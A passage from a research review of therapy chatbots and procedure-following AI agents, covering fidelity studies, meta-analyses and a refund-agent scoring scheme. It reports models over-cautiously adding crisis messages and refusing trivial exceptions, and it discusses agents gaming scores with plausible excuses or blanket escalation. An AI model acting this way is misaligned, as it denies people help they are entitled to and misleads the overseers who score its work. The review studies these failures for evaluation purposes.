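BN and colleagues also gave the models 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring, a CBT technique in which the therapist challenges an unhelpful thought and helps the client find a more balanced one. All four models did well, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.96. The researchers then added statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 of the exercises.

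They describe the results as a replication of the exposure test, but the models ranked differently. Qwen and Gemini, which had scored zero for fidelity at the highest severity, were almost unaffected and kept overall scores of 0.95. GPT-OSS fell to 0.74, often because it left the exercise unfinished. Sonnet, the most faithful model in the exposure test, fell to 0.84, mainly because it added safety check-ins.

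The judges scored whether the model avoided unnecessary safety messages, but those check-ins may have been necessary. A therapist who hears that a client has thought about self-harm would normally ask about it, even in the middle of an exercise.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between the tests. In the CBT exercises, the researchers told the models to stay in the therapist's role and not to mention crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. Their account of the exposure test includes no such instructions. If the models weren't told to conduct prolonged exposure, the low scores show how they respond to traumatic memories by default, rather than a failure to follow a procedure they were given. Their default responses still matter because many people use general chatbots for support.

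### Seven completed phases of uneven quality

Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan activities that are likely to improve their mood. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o deliver a single session of this therapy in seven phases, from an introduction to a closing summary. The prompt gave each phase a goal, criteria for finishing it, and good and bad examples. GPT-4o also played the clients, who were based on training cases and varied in age, severity of depression and willingness to cooperate.

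The chatbot completed all seven phases in all 48 sessions. Ten clinicians, eight of them trainees, read the transcripts and scored them on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, whose 14 items are each rated from 0 to 6. The scale's developers consider a score of 3 satisfactory.

| Component | Average score | Sessions scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing mood | 5.42 | 47 of 48 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 | – |
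| Encouraging the client to track activities and mood | 3.02 | – |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 | 27 of 48 |
| Average of all 14 components | 4.03 | – |

Positive reinforcement, which here means rewarding yourself for an activity so that you are more likely to repeat it, had its own phase. The chatbot therefore reached that phase in all 48 sessions, but it explained the idea satisfactorily in only 27. A checklist of phases would have given every session full marks for adherence and missed the differences in competence.

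The clinicians' comments help explain the difference. The chatbot was good at steps with an obvious end point, such as getting a mood rating or scheduling an activity. It was worse at judging whether the client's answer made sense. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether that was a good idea for this client.

Even the evidence for perfect adherence has a weakness, because it relies partly on a kind of self-report. The prompt told the chatbot to write a marker at the start of each phase, and the researchers checked completion by looking for the markers and a stop signal. Two sessions counted as complete even though the conversation turned into loose questions and answers and the clinicians gave low scores on nearly every component. In one, the simulated client kept asking for general advice, and in the other, the client kept asking what would happen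 if the plan didn't help.

The difference between the best and worst components is too large to be chance, but the scores themselves are approximate. Only one clinician scored each session in the main analysis. When another therapist rescored 18 of the sessions, the intraclass correlation for the average score was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.80. Scores for explaining reinforcement also varied so much between sessions that the true average for that component could easily be above 3.

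The simulated clients probably made the chatbot look better than it would with real ones. The clinicians rated them, on average, 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty and 2.75 for authenticity, and noted that they suggested pleasant activities far too readily. Real patients with depression often begin by saying they can't think of any. Some clients were described as having suicidal thoughts, but none mentioned them in the session, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. Its high safety score of 5.90 therefore doesn't measure how it would handle a crisis.

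### Sessions with real people

Two studies used human clients and the CTRS. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one CBT session with a chatbot. They compared the chatbot's scores with those in a meta-analysis of 18 earlier studies of human therapists.

In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) describes 30-minute chatbot sessions with students who had problems such as worry, perfectionism or nerves about presentations. The sessions averaged 49 messages. A second model monitored the time and the conversation and prompted the chatbot to move on to each new phase. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts.

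The chatbot reached the usual pass mark, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions (46%). Its average after adjustment was 38.1. The human therapists in the earlier studies averaged 40.3, so many of their sessions must have fallen short of the pass mark too. Without a human comparison like this, a shop that judged its refund agent against a pass mark wouldn't know whether its human staff passed more often.

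How the chatbot compares with human therapists depends on the quality of the human studies. Overall, it scored significantly below the therapists, by 0.30 standard deviations. It was only 0.08 below therapists in the six studies that the researchers considered most rigorous, a difference that could easily be chance, and it was 0.52 above therapists in five studies of medium quality. The overall gap must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies. If each study had equal weight, therapists in those studies would have outscored the chatbot by more than one standard deviation. They may have been better therapists, but lenient scoring in weaker studies seems at least as likely.

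The lack of a significant difference in the rigorous studies doesn't prove that the chatbot was as competent as the therapists. The therapists had different clients and different raters, who usually work from recordings and can hear tone of voice. The students who rated the chatbot read transcripts and knew an AI had written them, which could have made them harsher or more generous.

The scores for individual skills are more informative. According to Dolan, the chatbot scored above human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration but struggled with CBT-specific skills, including identifying key beliefs and guiding clients towards their own discoveries. It also had trouble adapting its strategy to the individual. Herbener was surprised by how much its skill varied between sessions, which matters because a patient will get only one of those sessions.

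#### The Limbic trial

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They work for Limbic, which sells AI tools for mental health care. The trial randomly assigned 227 participants to a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's "clinical reasoning layer" added. The models were versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians scored anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who had conducted each session.

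According to the company's summary, models with the added layer outscored both the plain models and the human therapists on every aspect of competence. Their average CTRS score was 43% higher than that of the plain models. The design is stronger than the others because all three groups took part in the same trial, and the clinicians who rated them didn't know which group they were scoring. Comparing the same models with and without the layer also gives good evidence that the layer raised the scores.

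The published headline figures are harder to interpret. A 43% increase could take a chatbot from 25 points to 36, still below the pass mark, or from 35 to 50. Limbic also reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. If the three groups were about the same size, the top tenth of the human group would be about eight sessions, a small sample for such a strong claim. The company's summary says the 74.3% figure comes from "clinician wellbeing ratings", but its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, omits this qualification.

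The press release also states that Limbic's own team led the study. The company benefits if its layer beats both plain models and therapists, so the result needs replication by researchers with no stake in it. Blinding the raters helps, but the choices of which therapists to recruit, how to set up the competing models and which comparisons to publicise could still favour Limbic. Raters may also have recognised a language model's style.

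The clinicians saw a clear difference between the AI and the human therapists, but the participants' scores for the two did not differ significantly. Clients in the earlier studies of self-report were also poor at noticing how closely a therapist followed the treatment.

### Following the method too rigidly

The studies so far mostly treat departures from the method as failures, but a chatbot can also fail by following its method when it should adapt. Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University studied language models instructed to deliver CBT, as Psychiatric News Alert reported in *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations* (2025). The researchers talked to peer counsellors who had discussed their own problems with the models in 110 sessions. They then simulated 27 more sessions based on published transcripts of human therapy, and three licensed psychologists looked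 for ethical violations.

One problem was rigid adherence, in which the models overlooked people's circumstances and offered everyone the same simplified interventions. They also wrote at length, imposed solutions and agreed too readily with clients' harmful beliefs about themselves and others. Scholich and colleagues (2025) likewise found that chatbots offered validation and reassurance but gave directive advice without asking enough questions first.

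An adherence checklist would give credit for some of this behaviour. A chatbot that asks for the evidence against a negative thought has carried out a standard CBT step, even if the client has just explained that the thought is true and they really are about to lose their home. A competence scale should count this as an error. The refund protocol could produce a milder version. If a customer writes, "Yes, $48 back to my card is fine", before the agent has asked, an agent that still asks the standard question about the amount is following step four exactly but wasting the customer's time.

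In early tests, Kuhlmeier and colleagues found that giving their chatbot more freedom in conversation made it follow the protocol less closely and less consistently, so they made it go through the phases in a fixed order. This kept most sessions on track, though it may also have contributed to the abrupt transitions the clinicians noticed. They propose writing more of the judgement into the procedure. For example, if a client suggests food as a reward, the chatbot would accept the idea and then help find an alternative. Such rules can cover problems developers have already seen, but someone has to anticipate each one.

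Iftikhar and colleagues also found that models responded indifferently to some crises or failed to refer people to help. BN and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. Models in their study offered crisis lines to patients who were safely describing a memory. A developer who simply made a chatbot more or less cautious would fix one problem and worsen the other. The chatbot has to distinguish a dangerous situation from a distressing exercise, so a test needs to include both.

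The Brown study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do. The psychologists were looking for violations, and they did not assess matching sessions by human therapists, who can also be rigid.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main studies, along with *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024), which trained three small models on CBT.

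| Study | Performer | Client | Scale | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN and colleagues, exposure test | Four models, one reply each time | Lines from synthetic patients | Six-point rubric | Three language models | Fidelity of 0 to 0.11 out of 1 at the highest severity |
| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | GPT-4o with a seven-phase prompt | Simulated by GPT-4o | Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale | Ten clinicians, one per session | Average of 4.03 out of 6 |
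| Herbener and colleagues | Chatbot with a second model guiding it | 65 students with mild to moderate distress | CTRS | Graduate students, not blinded | 30 of 65 sessions reached 40 out of 66 |
| Rollwage and colleagues | Models with and without an added layer, and therapists | 227 live participants | CTRS | 22 blinded clinicians | Models with the layer outscored therapists |
| Iftikhar and colleagues | Several models told to use CBT | Peer counsellors and simulated clients | Ethical standards | Three psychologists | Rigid methods and poor crisis handling, among other problems |
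| *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* | Three small models trained on CBT | Simulated | Modified CTRS | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Averages of 64 to 68 |

Scores on scales with the same name aren't always comparable. One of the small CBT models averaged 67.86 points, more than the maximum on the standard CTRS, because that study used a modified version, so the score can't be compared with the 38.1 from the student sessions. The modified scale is still useful for comparing the study's own models, and training on CBT raised their scores by an average of 11.33 points.

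The choice of clients may matter even more. BN and colleagues chose moments of intense distress, while Herbener and colleagues studied students with everyday worries and excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* notes a similar gap in most chatbot studies, which recruit people with mild to moderate symptoms. A chatbot could do as well as therapists with these clients and still do badly with someone who is traumatised or suicidal.

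Researchers can use simulated clients to test those cases without putting anyone at risk, but the clients have to be difficult enough. Steenstra and colleagues gave theirs an internal state, including levels of hopelessness and confidence, that changed in response to what the AI therapist wrote. In 369 simulated sessions of motivational interviewing for alcohol problems, AI therapists sometimes affirmed patients' delusions or failed to defuse a suicide risk. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' more agreeable clients never exposed such problems. Steenstra and colleagues point out that using people to play patients has a different limitation, because a bad session doesn't actually harm them.

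The raters also saw different amounts of conversation. BN and colleagues scored single replies, TherapyGym's sessions had ten messages, and the student sessions had about 49. Structure, pacing, homework and a gradual loss of direction can appear only in a longer session.

The software around the model is another likely reason. Kuhlmeier and colleagues built the phases into the prompt, Herbener and colleagues used a second model to manage the session, and Limbic added its reasoning layer. The exposure study describes no comparable support. Only the Limbic trial compared the same models with and without such support, but its result agrees with Schabert and Peters' finding that agents follow a business procedure more closely when software releases it one step at a time.

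Despite these differences, the results are fairly consistent. With a detailed procedure and a cooperative client, chatbots can usually carry out the visible steps of a structured session, and they nearly always sound warm. Their scores are lower and more variable when they must judge an answer, adapt to the person or return to the treatment after a challenge. The main exception is Limbic, which reports gains even on technical skills such as guided discovery. Most of the studies used models that now have successors, and the newer models would probably score differently.

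A better comparison would give several chatbots and human therapists the same manual and the same range of clients, including some who resist the method and some who disclose a risk. It would also repeat each simulated case, which Kuhlmeier and colleagues did not do. At least two clinicians who know the treatment could then score each session without knowing who conducted it.

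## Does following the procedure more closely give better results?

Psychotherapy researchers have tested whether patients improve more when their therapists score higher on fidelity to a treatment manual. The correlations with improvement are small for competence and close to zero for adherence, although several problems with the studies could make them too low.

### Reviews of therapy studies

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies, mostly of adults. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for therapists' adherence and 0.07 for their competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. The link with competence was stronger in studies of depression and in studies that did not adjust for the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. Some of the apparent effect of competence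 may therefore come from a good relationship, although competent therapists may also build better relationships.

In 2014, Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues reviewed seven studies of cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Power and colleagues, the review found that therapists' competence correlated with patients' outcomes, at 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression, but found no significant link between therapists' adherence and outcomes.

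Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found that adherence had a small but significant correlation with outcome in 35 studies of children and adolescents, while competence had no significant correlation. Adherence explained just under 1% of the variation in outcomes. They found no clear sign that journals had favoured positive results, but correcting for a moderate bias of this kind would lower the adherence correlation from 0.10 to 0.07.

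The largest review is Power and colleagues' own, with 62 studies of adults. An asterisk in the table marks a significant correlation.

| Review | Adherence | Competence | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | Not significant | 0.24* | – |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignored therapist clustering | 0.06 | 0.17* | 0.15* |
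| Power and colleagues, studies that allowed for it | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23* |

Clustering matters because the outcomes of patients who share a therapist are not independent. If one warm and skilful therapist treats ten patients who all recover, a study that ignores clustering counts this as ten separate pieces of evidence for skill. The competence correlation was much lower in studies that allowed for clustering, but there were only seven, and their 95% interval of −0.15 to 0.21 doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.17.

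The figures for combined measures come from even fewer samples, four in one group and three in the other. Power and colleagues also found that researchers disagreed about what these measures should contain. Some included differentiation, while others combined only adherence and competence. The 0.23 is therefore weak evidence that all three components together predict outcomes better than competence alone.

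With a correlation of 0.17, therapist competence explains about 3% of the variation in outcomes. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 55% of patients whose therapist is above the median in competence will do better than the median patient, compared with 45% of the others. The difference is modest, but Power and colleagues point out that other parts of therapy have small effects too. For example, the alliance between therapist and patient explains about 8% of the variation.

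More recent reviews are also mixed. *Does technique matter?* (2024) pooled 13 studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between therapists' use of techniques and outcomes. The correlation was 0.29 for psychodynamic techniques, which explore feelings and relationship patterns, and a non-significant 0.09 for cognitive-behavioural ones. These studies measured how much therapists used various techniques, not how closely they followed a particular manual. *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs* reviewed 18 studies. Better delivery was associated with better results on every outcome in six studies, some outcomes in eight and none in four. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, which compared humanistic therapies with others, found no sign that adherence affected which treatment did better.

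### A strong result for social anxiety

One study found a much stronger link with competence. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) analysed recordings of 34 patients treated by ten therapists in a German trial. The treatment lasted up to 16 sessions and included role plays, video feedback and experiments in which patients tested their fears in social situations.

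The researchers chose two sessions per patient, one from the middle of treatment and one from the beginning or end. Two raters scored each session independently, without knowing how the patient had done. They rated competence, overall adherence and how difficult the patient was. The raters agreed well on competence (an ICC of 0.84) and adherence (0.83). Other assessors rated the patients' improvement.

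With adherence and patient difficulty held constant, patients whose therapists scored one standard deviation higher for competence improved 0.79 standard deviations more on a general rating and 0.59 more on a social anxiety scale. The corresponding figures for adherence were 0.02 and 0.09, and neither was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that adherence may have failed to predict outcomes because it varied so little. But adherence scores varied more than average competence scores (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.52 on scales from 0 to 6), so this can't be the whole explanation. The overlap between adherence and competence scores may matter more. The analysis shows only that adherence added nothing to the prediction once competence was known, so adherence might have predicted improvement if analysed alone.

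The competence items that best predicted improvement mostly required judgement, such as pacing the session and choosing a suitable strategy. Setting an agenda and assigning homework had weaker, non-significant correlations with improvement. A checklist of visible steps might therefore miss much of what helped these patients, though 34 patients are too few to rank the items with confidence.

The study also can't show that competence caused the improvement. Some ratings came from late sessions, when a patient who had already improved would have made the therapist's job easier. The raters did not know the final results, but they could see on the tape how the patient was doing. Patient difficulty ratings should have picked up some of this, but most patients scored low on that item.

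### Why the correlations might be too low

Trials train and supervise their therapists, so few therapists in them follow the manual badly. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, therapists' average adherence ranged from 3.83 to 5.43, all above the 3.0 minimum for adequate work. Such a study can compare good adherence with very good adherence, but it can't show what happens when a therapist abandons the manual.

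If *r* is the correlation among all therapists and *u* is the trial therapists' standard deviation divided by that of all therapists, the correlation in the trial is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

With a correlation of 0.30 among all therapists and half the usual variation in the trial, this gives about 0.16.

Measurement error lowers correlations further. The attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fidelity scores × reliability of outcome scores)

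If the fidelity scores have a reliability of 0.50 and the outcome scores 0.80, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.19 (0.30 × √(0.50 × 0.80)). With both problems together, it would appear as about 0.10.

By the same formulas, correcting Webb and colleagues' adherence figure of 0.02 for both unreliable scores and similar therapists would raise it only to about 0.06. Correcting Power and colleagues' competence figure of 0.17 for unreliable scores alone would raise it to about 0.27. These problems could therefore hide a moderate effect of competence, but they would have to be much worse than this to hide a moderate average effect of adherence.

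*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, a Stockholm study with 85 patients, found no link between outcomes and either adherence or competence, even in ordinary clinics, where therapists should vary more than in trials. It was a weak test because the clinics already emphasised treatment protocols, 76% of the therapists passed a competence test, and observers scored only one session per patient.

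The link may also be clearer at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* cites a study in which results did not improve steadily as therapists became more competent, but the most competent 10% had better results and the least competent 10% had the worst. Collyer and colleagues mention research in which results stopped improving much once people had carried out about 60–80% of a programme. Similarly, raising a refund agent's adherence from 90% to 95% might bring no gain, even if a fall to 30% would make its results much worse.

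#### When the patient affects both scores

Patients influence how closely therapists can follow a manual. In *Treatment Adherence*, Owen and Hilsenroth (2014) cite estimates that 12% to 69% of the variation in adherence comes from the patient or from how patient and therapist interact. A motivated patient may make adherence easier and recover faster, which would exaggerate the benefit of adherence. A struggling patient may prompt the therapist to use more of the prescribed techniques, which would hide that benefit.

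An invented example with refunds shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose staff can make an extra check of the order history, and it reduces complaints in both simple and difficult cases:

| Cases | Complaints with the check | Complaints without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simple cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 100 difficult cases | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All cases | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

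Across all cases, the check appears to increase complaints because staff use it mostly in difficult ones. A shop testing an AI agent can avoid this problem by running the same test cases with and without the check.

#### Too little and too much

If moderate adherence leads to better results than either low or high adherence, the average correlation between adherence and results could be zero even though adherence matters a great deal. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counselling that found this pattern. Collyer and colleagues could not test for it because too few studies of children had examined it.

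Owen and Hilsenroth examined a different kind of flexibility: how much a therapist's adherence varies during one client's treatment. Raters scored 28 trainee therapists' use of psychodynamic techniques with 70 clients at the third session, the ninth and near the end. Treatments in which the scores varied more had better results. This variation explained about 10% of the differences in outcome, after controlling for the alliance and the therapist's average adherence with each client. But three sessions give only a rough measure of variation, and a client who improves may need different techniques later.

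Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, cite studies in which rigid adherence seemed harmful. They also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between treatments with and without manuals. They take this as support for letting therapists improvise, but it is equally consistent with manuals neither helping nor harming much.

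Some prescribed steps may not help. Collyer and colleagues describe a group counselling study in which encouragement reduced anxiety, but challenging the group members made their aggression and schoolwork worse. A total adherence score would have combined the useful steps with the harmful one.

### Compliance and accuracy in agents

Some of these questions are easier to study in AI agents because researchers can change how closely an agent follows a procedure. Elkoussy and Perez found a correlation of about 0.60 between compliance and accuracy across combinations of model and workflow. That is far higher than the correlation in therapy, but the tasks were calculations in which each step produced a number that later steps needed. Difficult workflows probably also lowered both compliance and accuracy, which would raise the correlation.

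The software that blocked rule-breaking calls with a warning made most of the models more compliant, but average accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that the correlation greatly overstates how much accuracy improves when software makes an agent more compliant, perhaps because many of the rules the software enforced didn't affect the answer. In Schabert and Peters' study, the stronger models gave fewer correct answers when they received a procedure one step at a time.

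Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with its compliance score as half of the reward. On workflow patterns it had not seen in training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and accuracy by 38. But another quarter of the reward was for correct answers, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy gain came from following the procedure.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a safeguard closer to the refund case. Before an agent changes a record, a second model reads the conversation and checks the proposed call against the policy. If a prerequisite is missing, the second model blocks the call and tells the agent what to do or ask next. On retail and telecom tasks, agents still made the changes they were supposed to make, and their overall consistency across four attempts improved modestly. Part of this gain follows from how success is defined, because some tasks count as successful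 only if the agent refuses a request the policy forbids.

### Steps required whatever the result

Some steps in a procedure are meant to improve the result. Others establish consent or authorisation, or leave a record for an auditor, and the agent must do them even if skipping them would change nothing else. Correlations between compliance and outcomes can test only the first kind. For example, if a customer would have agreed to a $48 refund anyway, asking for confirmation doesn't improve the outcome, but an agent that issues the refund without asking has still acted without permission.

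| Refund step | Main purpose | How to test its value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the order and read the date | Reaching the right decision | Compare decisions with and without the step |
| Verify identity | Preventing fraud and establishing who may request the refund | Use test cases with impostors, which cover only the first purpose |
| Get the customer's confirmation | Consent | Results can't settle it |
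| Escalate orders above $200 | Authorisation, and perhaps better decisions | Compare decisions with and without a human, which covers only the second purpose |

A useful safeguard can also look pointless in ordinary results if the danger it guards against is rare. Suppose 1 in 500 refund requests comes from an impostor. In 200 runs without an identity check, there is a 67% chance that no impostor appears (0.998²⁰⁰), in which case the check would seem to have no benefit. In a medical example, Elkoussy and Perez consider an agent's work incorrect because it skipped a required check for reasons the patient shouldn't have the treatment, even though the treatment it recommended was right.

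A low correlation between adherence and results is therefore a reason to review the steps meant to improve results, but it isn't evidence for or against keeping the steps for consent and authorisation. Cao and colleagues' gates suit those steps because a good result can't make up for failing one.

### When the protocol seems wrong for the case

A capable agent may notice that following a rule would defeat its purpose. In a test case from *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), a store accepts no returns without a receipt, and a customer without one brings back an unopened gift from a brand that only this store sells. If the receipt is meant to prove where the item came from, the brand already proves that.

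People often consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording when they decide whether someone broke it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes research on a rule that bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes goes against the rule's wording but not its purpose.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared language models from four families with 303 people. The people made more exceptions when the violation was small, while the models refused almost every time. Some models wouldn't buy flour that cost one cent more than a friend's limit. These are older models, and matching people's choices isn't always the right goal, since a shop may want to apply its return window equally to everyone. But the result suggests that scoring every departure as a failure has a real drawback, as do the over-rigid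 therapy chatbots. The agent that ignored SOP-Bench's faulty barcode tool also got more answers right than the one that followed it.

The case against rewarding departures is that an agent can write a plausible reason for almost any skipped step. If reviewers accept 30% of bad reasons, an agent that skips a fifth of its steps and gives a bad reason each time would score 86% instead of 80%. Training on these scores could teach the agent to write better excuses. Customers could also learn which stories get them a refund.

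The agent may also not know why a rule exists. A limit that looks arbitrary in one conversation may exist to stop fraud that is visible only across thousands of orders. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* also found less variety in one model's answers than in those of a comparable group of people. An agent that makes a bad exception could therefore repeat it with every similar customer, whereas a human employee's mistake would affect only that employee's cases.

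#### Scoring a departure

Boswell and colleagues' approach to therapy specifies in advance when the therapist should depart from the protocol and what to do next. For example, if a patient's motivation drops, the therapist can switch temporarily to motivational interviewing. A shop could write similar rules, which would make some justified departures part of the protocol.

The agent can escalate cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose the order record says a kettle arrived 34 days ago, but a courier's note shows that it first went to the wrong address and reached the customer six days later. The customer has had it for only 28 days. The refund agent isn't allowed to promise an exception, but it can send the case to a human colleague with both dates. Escalating a cheap order currently scores 0 on the refund scale, so the scale would need an exemption for cases like this.

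The shop could score departures as follows:

| What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|
| Escalated the case and cited a conflict that the records confirm | Full credit |
| Left out a step meant only to improve the result, after recording a reason that the log confirms | No score until a person reviews it |
| Left out a step for consent or authorisation without escalating | Failure, whatever the reason |
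| Gave a reason only afterwards, or one that the records contradict | Failure |
| Departed from the protocol without giving a reason | Failure |

The reviewer should decide whether the reason was good before learning how the case ended. Otherwise, a reckless refund to an honest customer would look like good judgement. The shop should also report the number of departures and escalations separately from the adherence score, because an agent could escalate every awkward case to avoid making decisions.

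The shop can test whether the agent responds to evidence, and not just to a persuasive story, by running pairs of cases in which the customer makes the same claim about a late delivery. The courier's note confirms the claim in one case and shows in the other that the kettle arrived on the original date. The agent should escalate the first and refuse the second. If it escalates both, the customer's story is probably enough to change its decision, and the shop should not let it depart from the protocol on its own.
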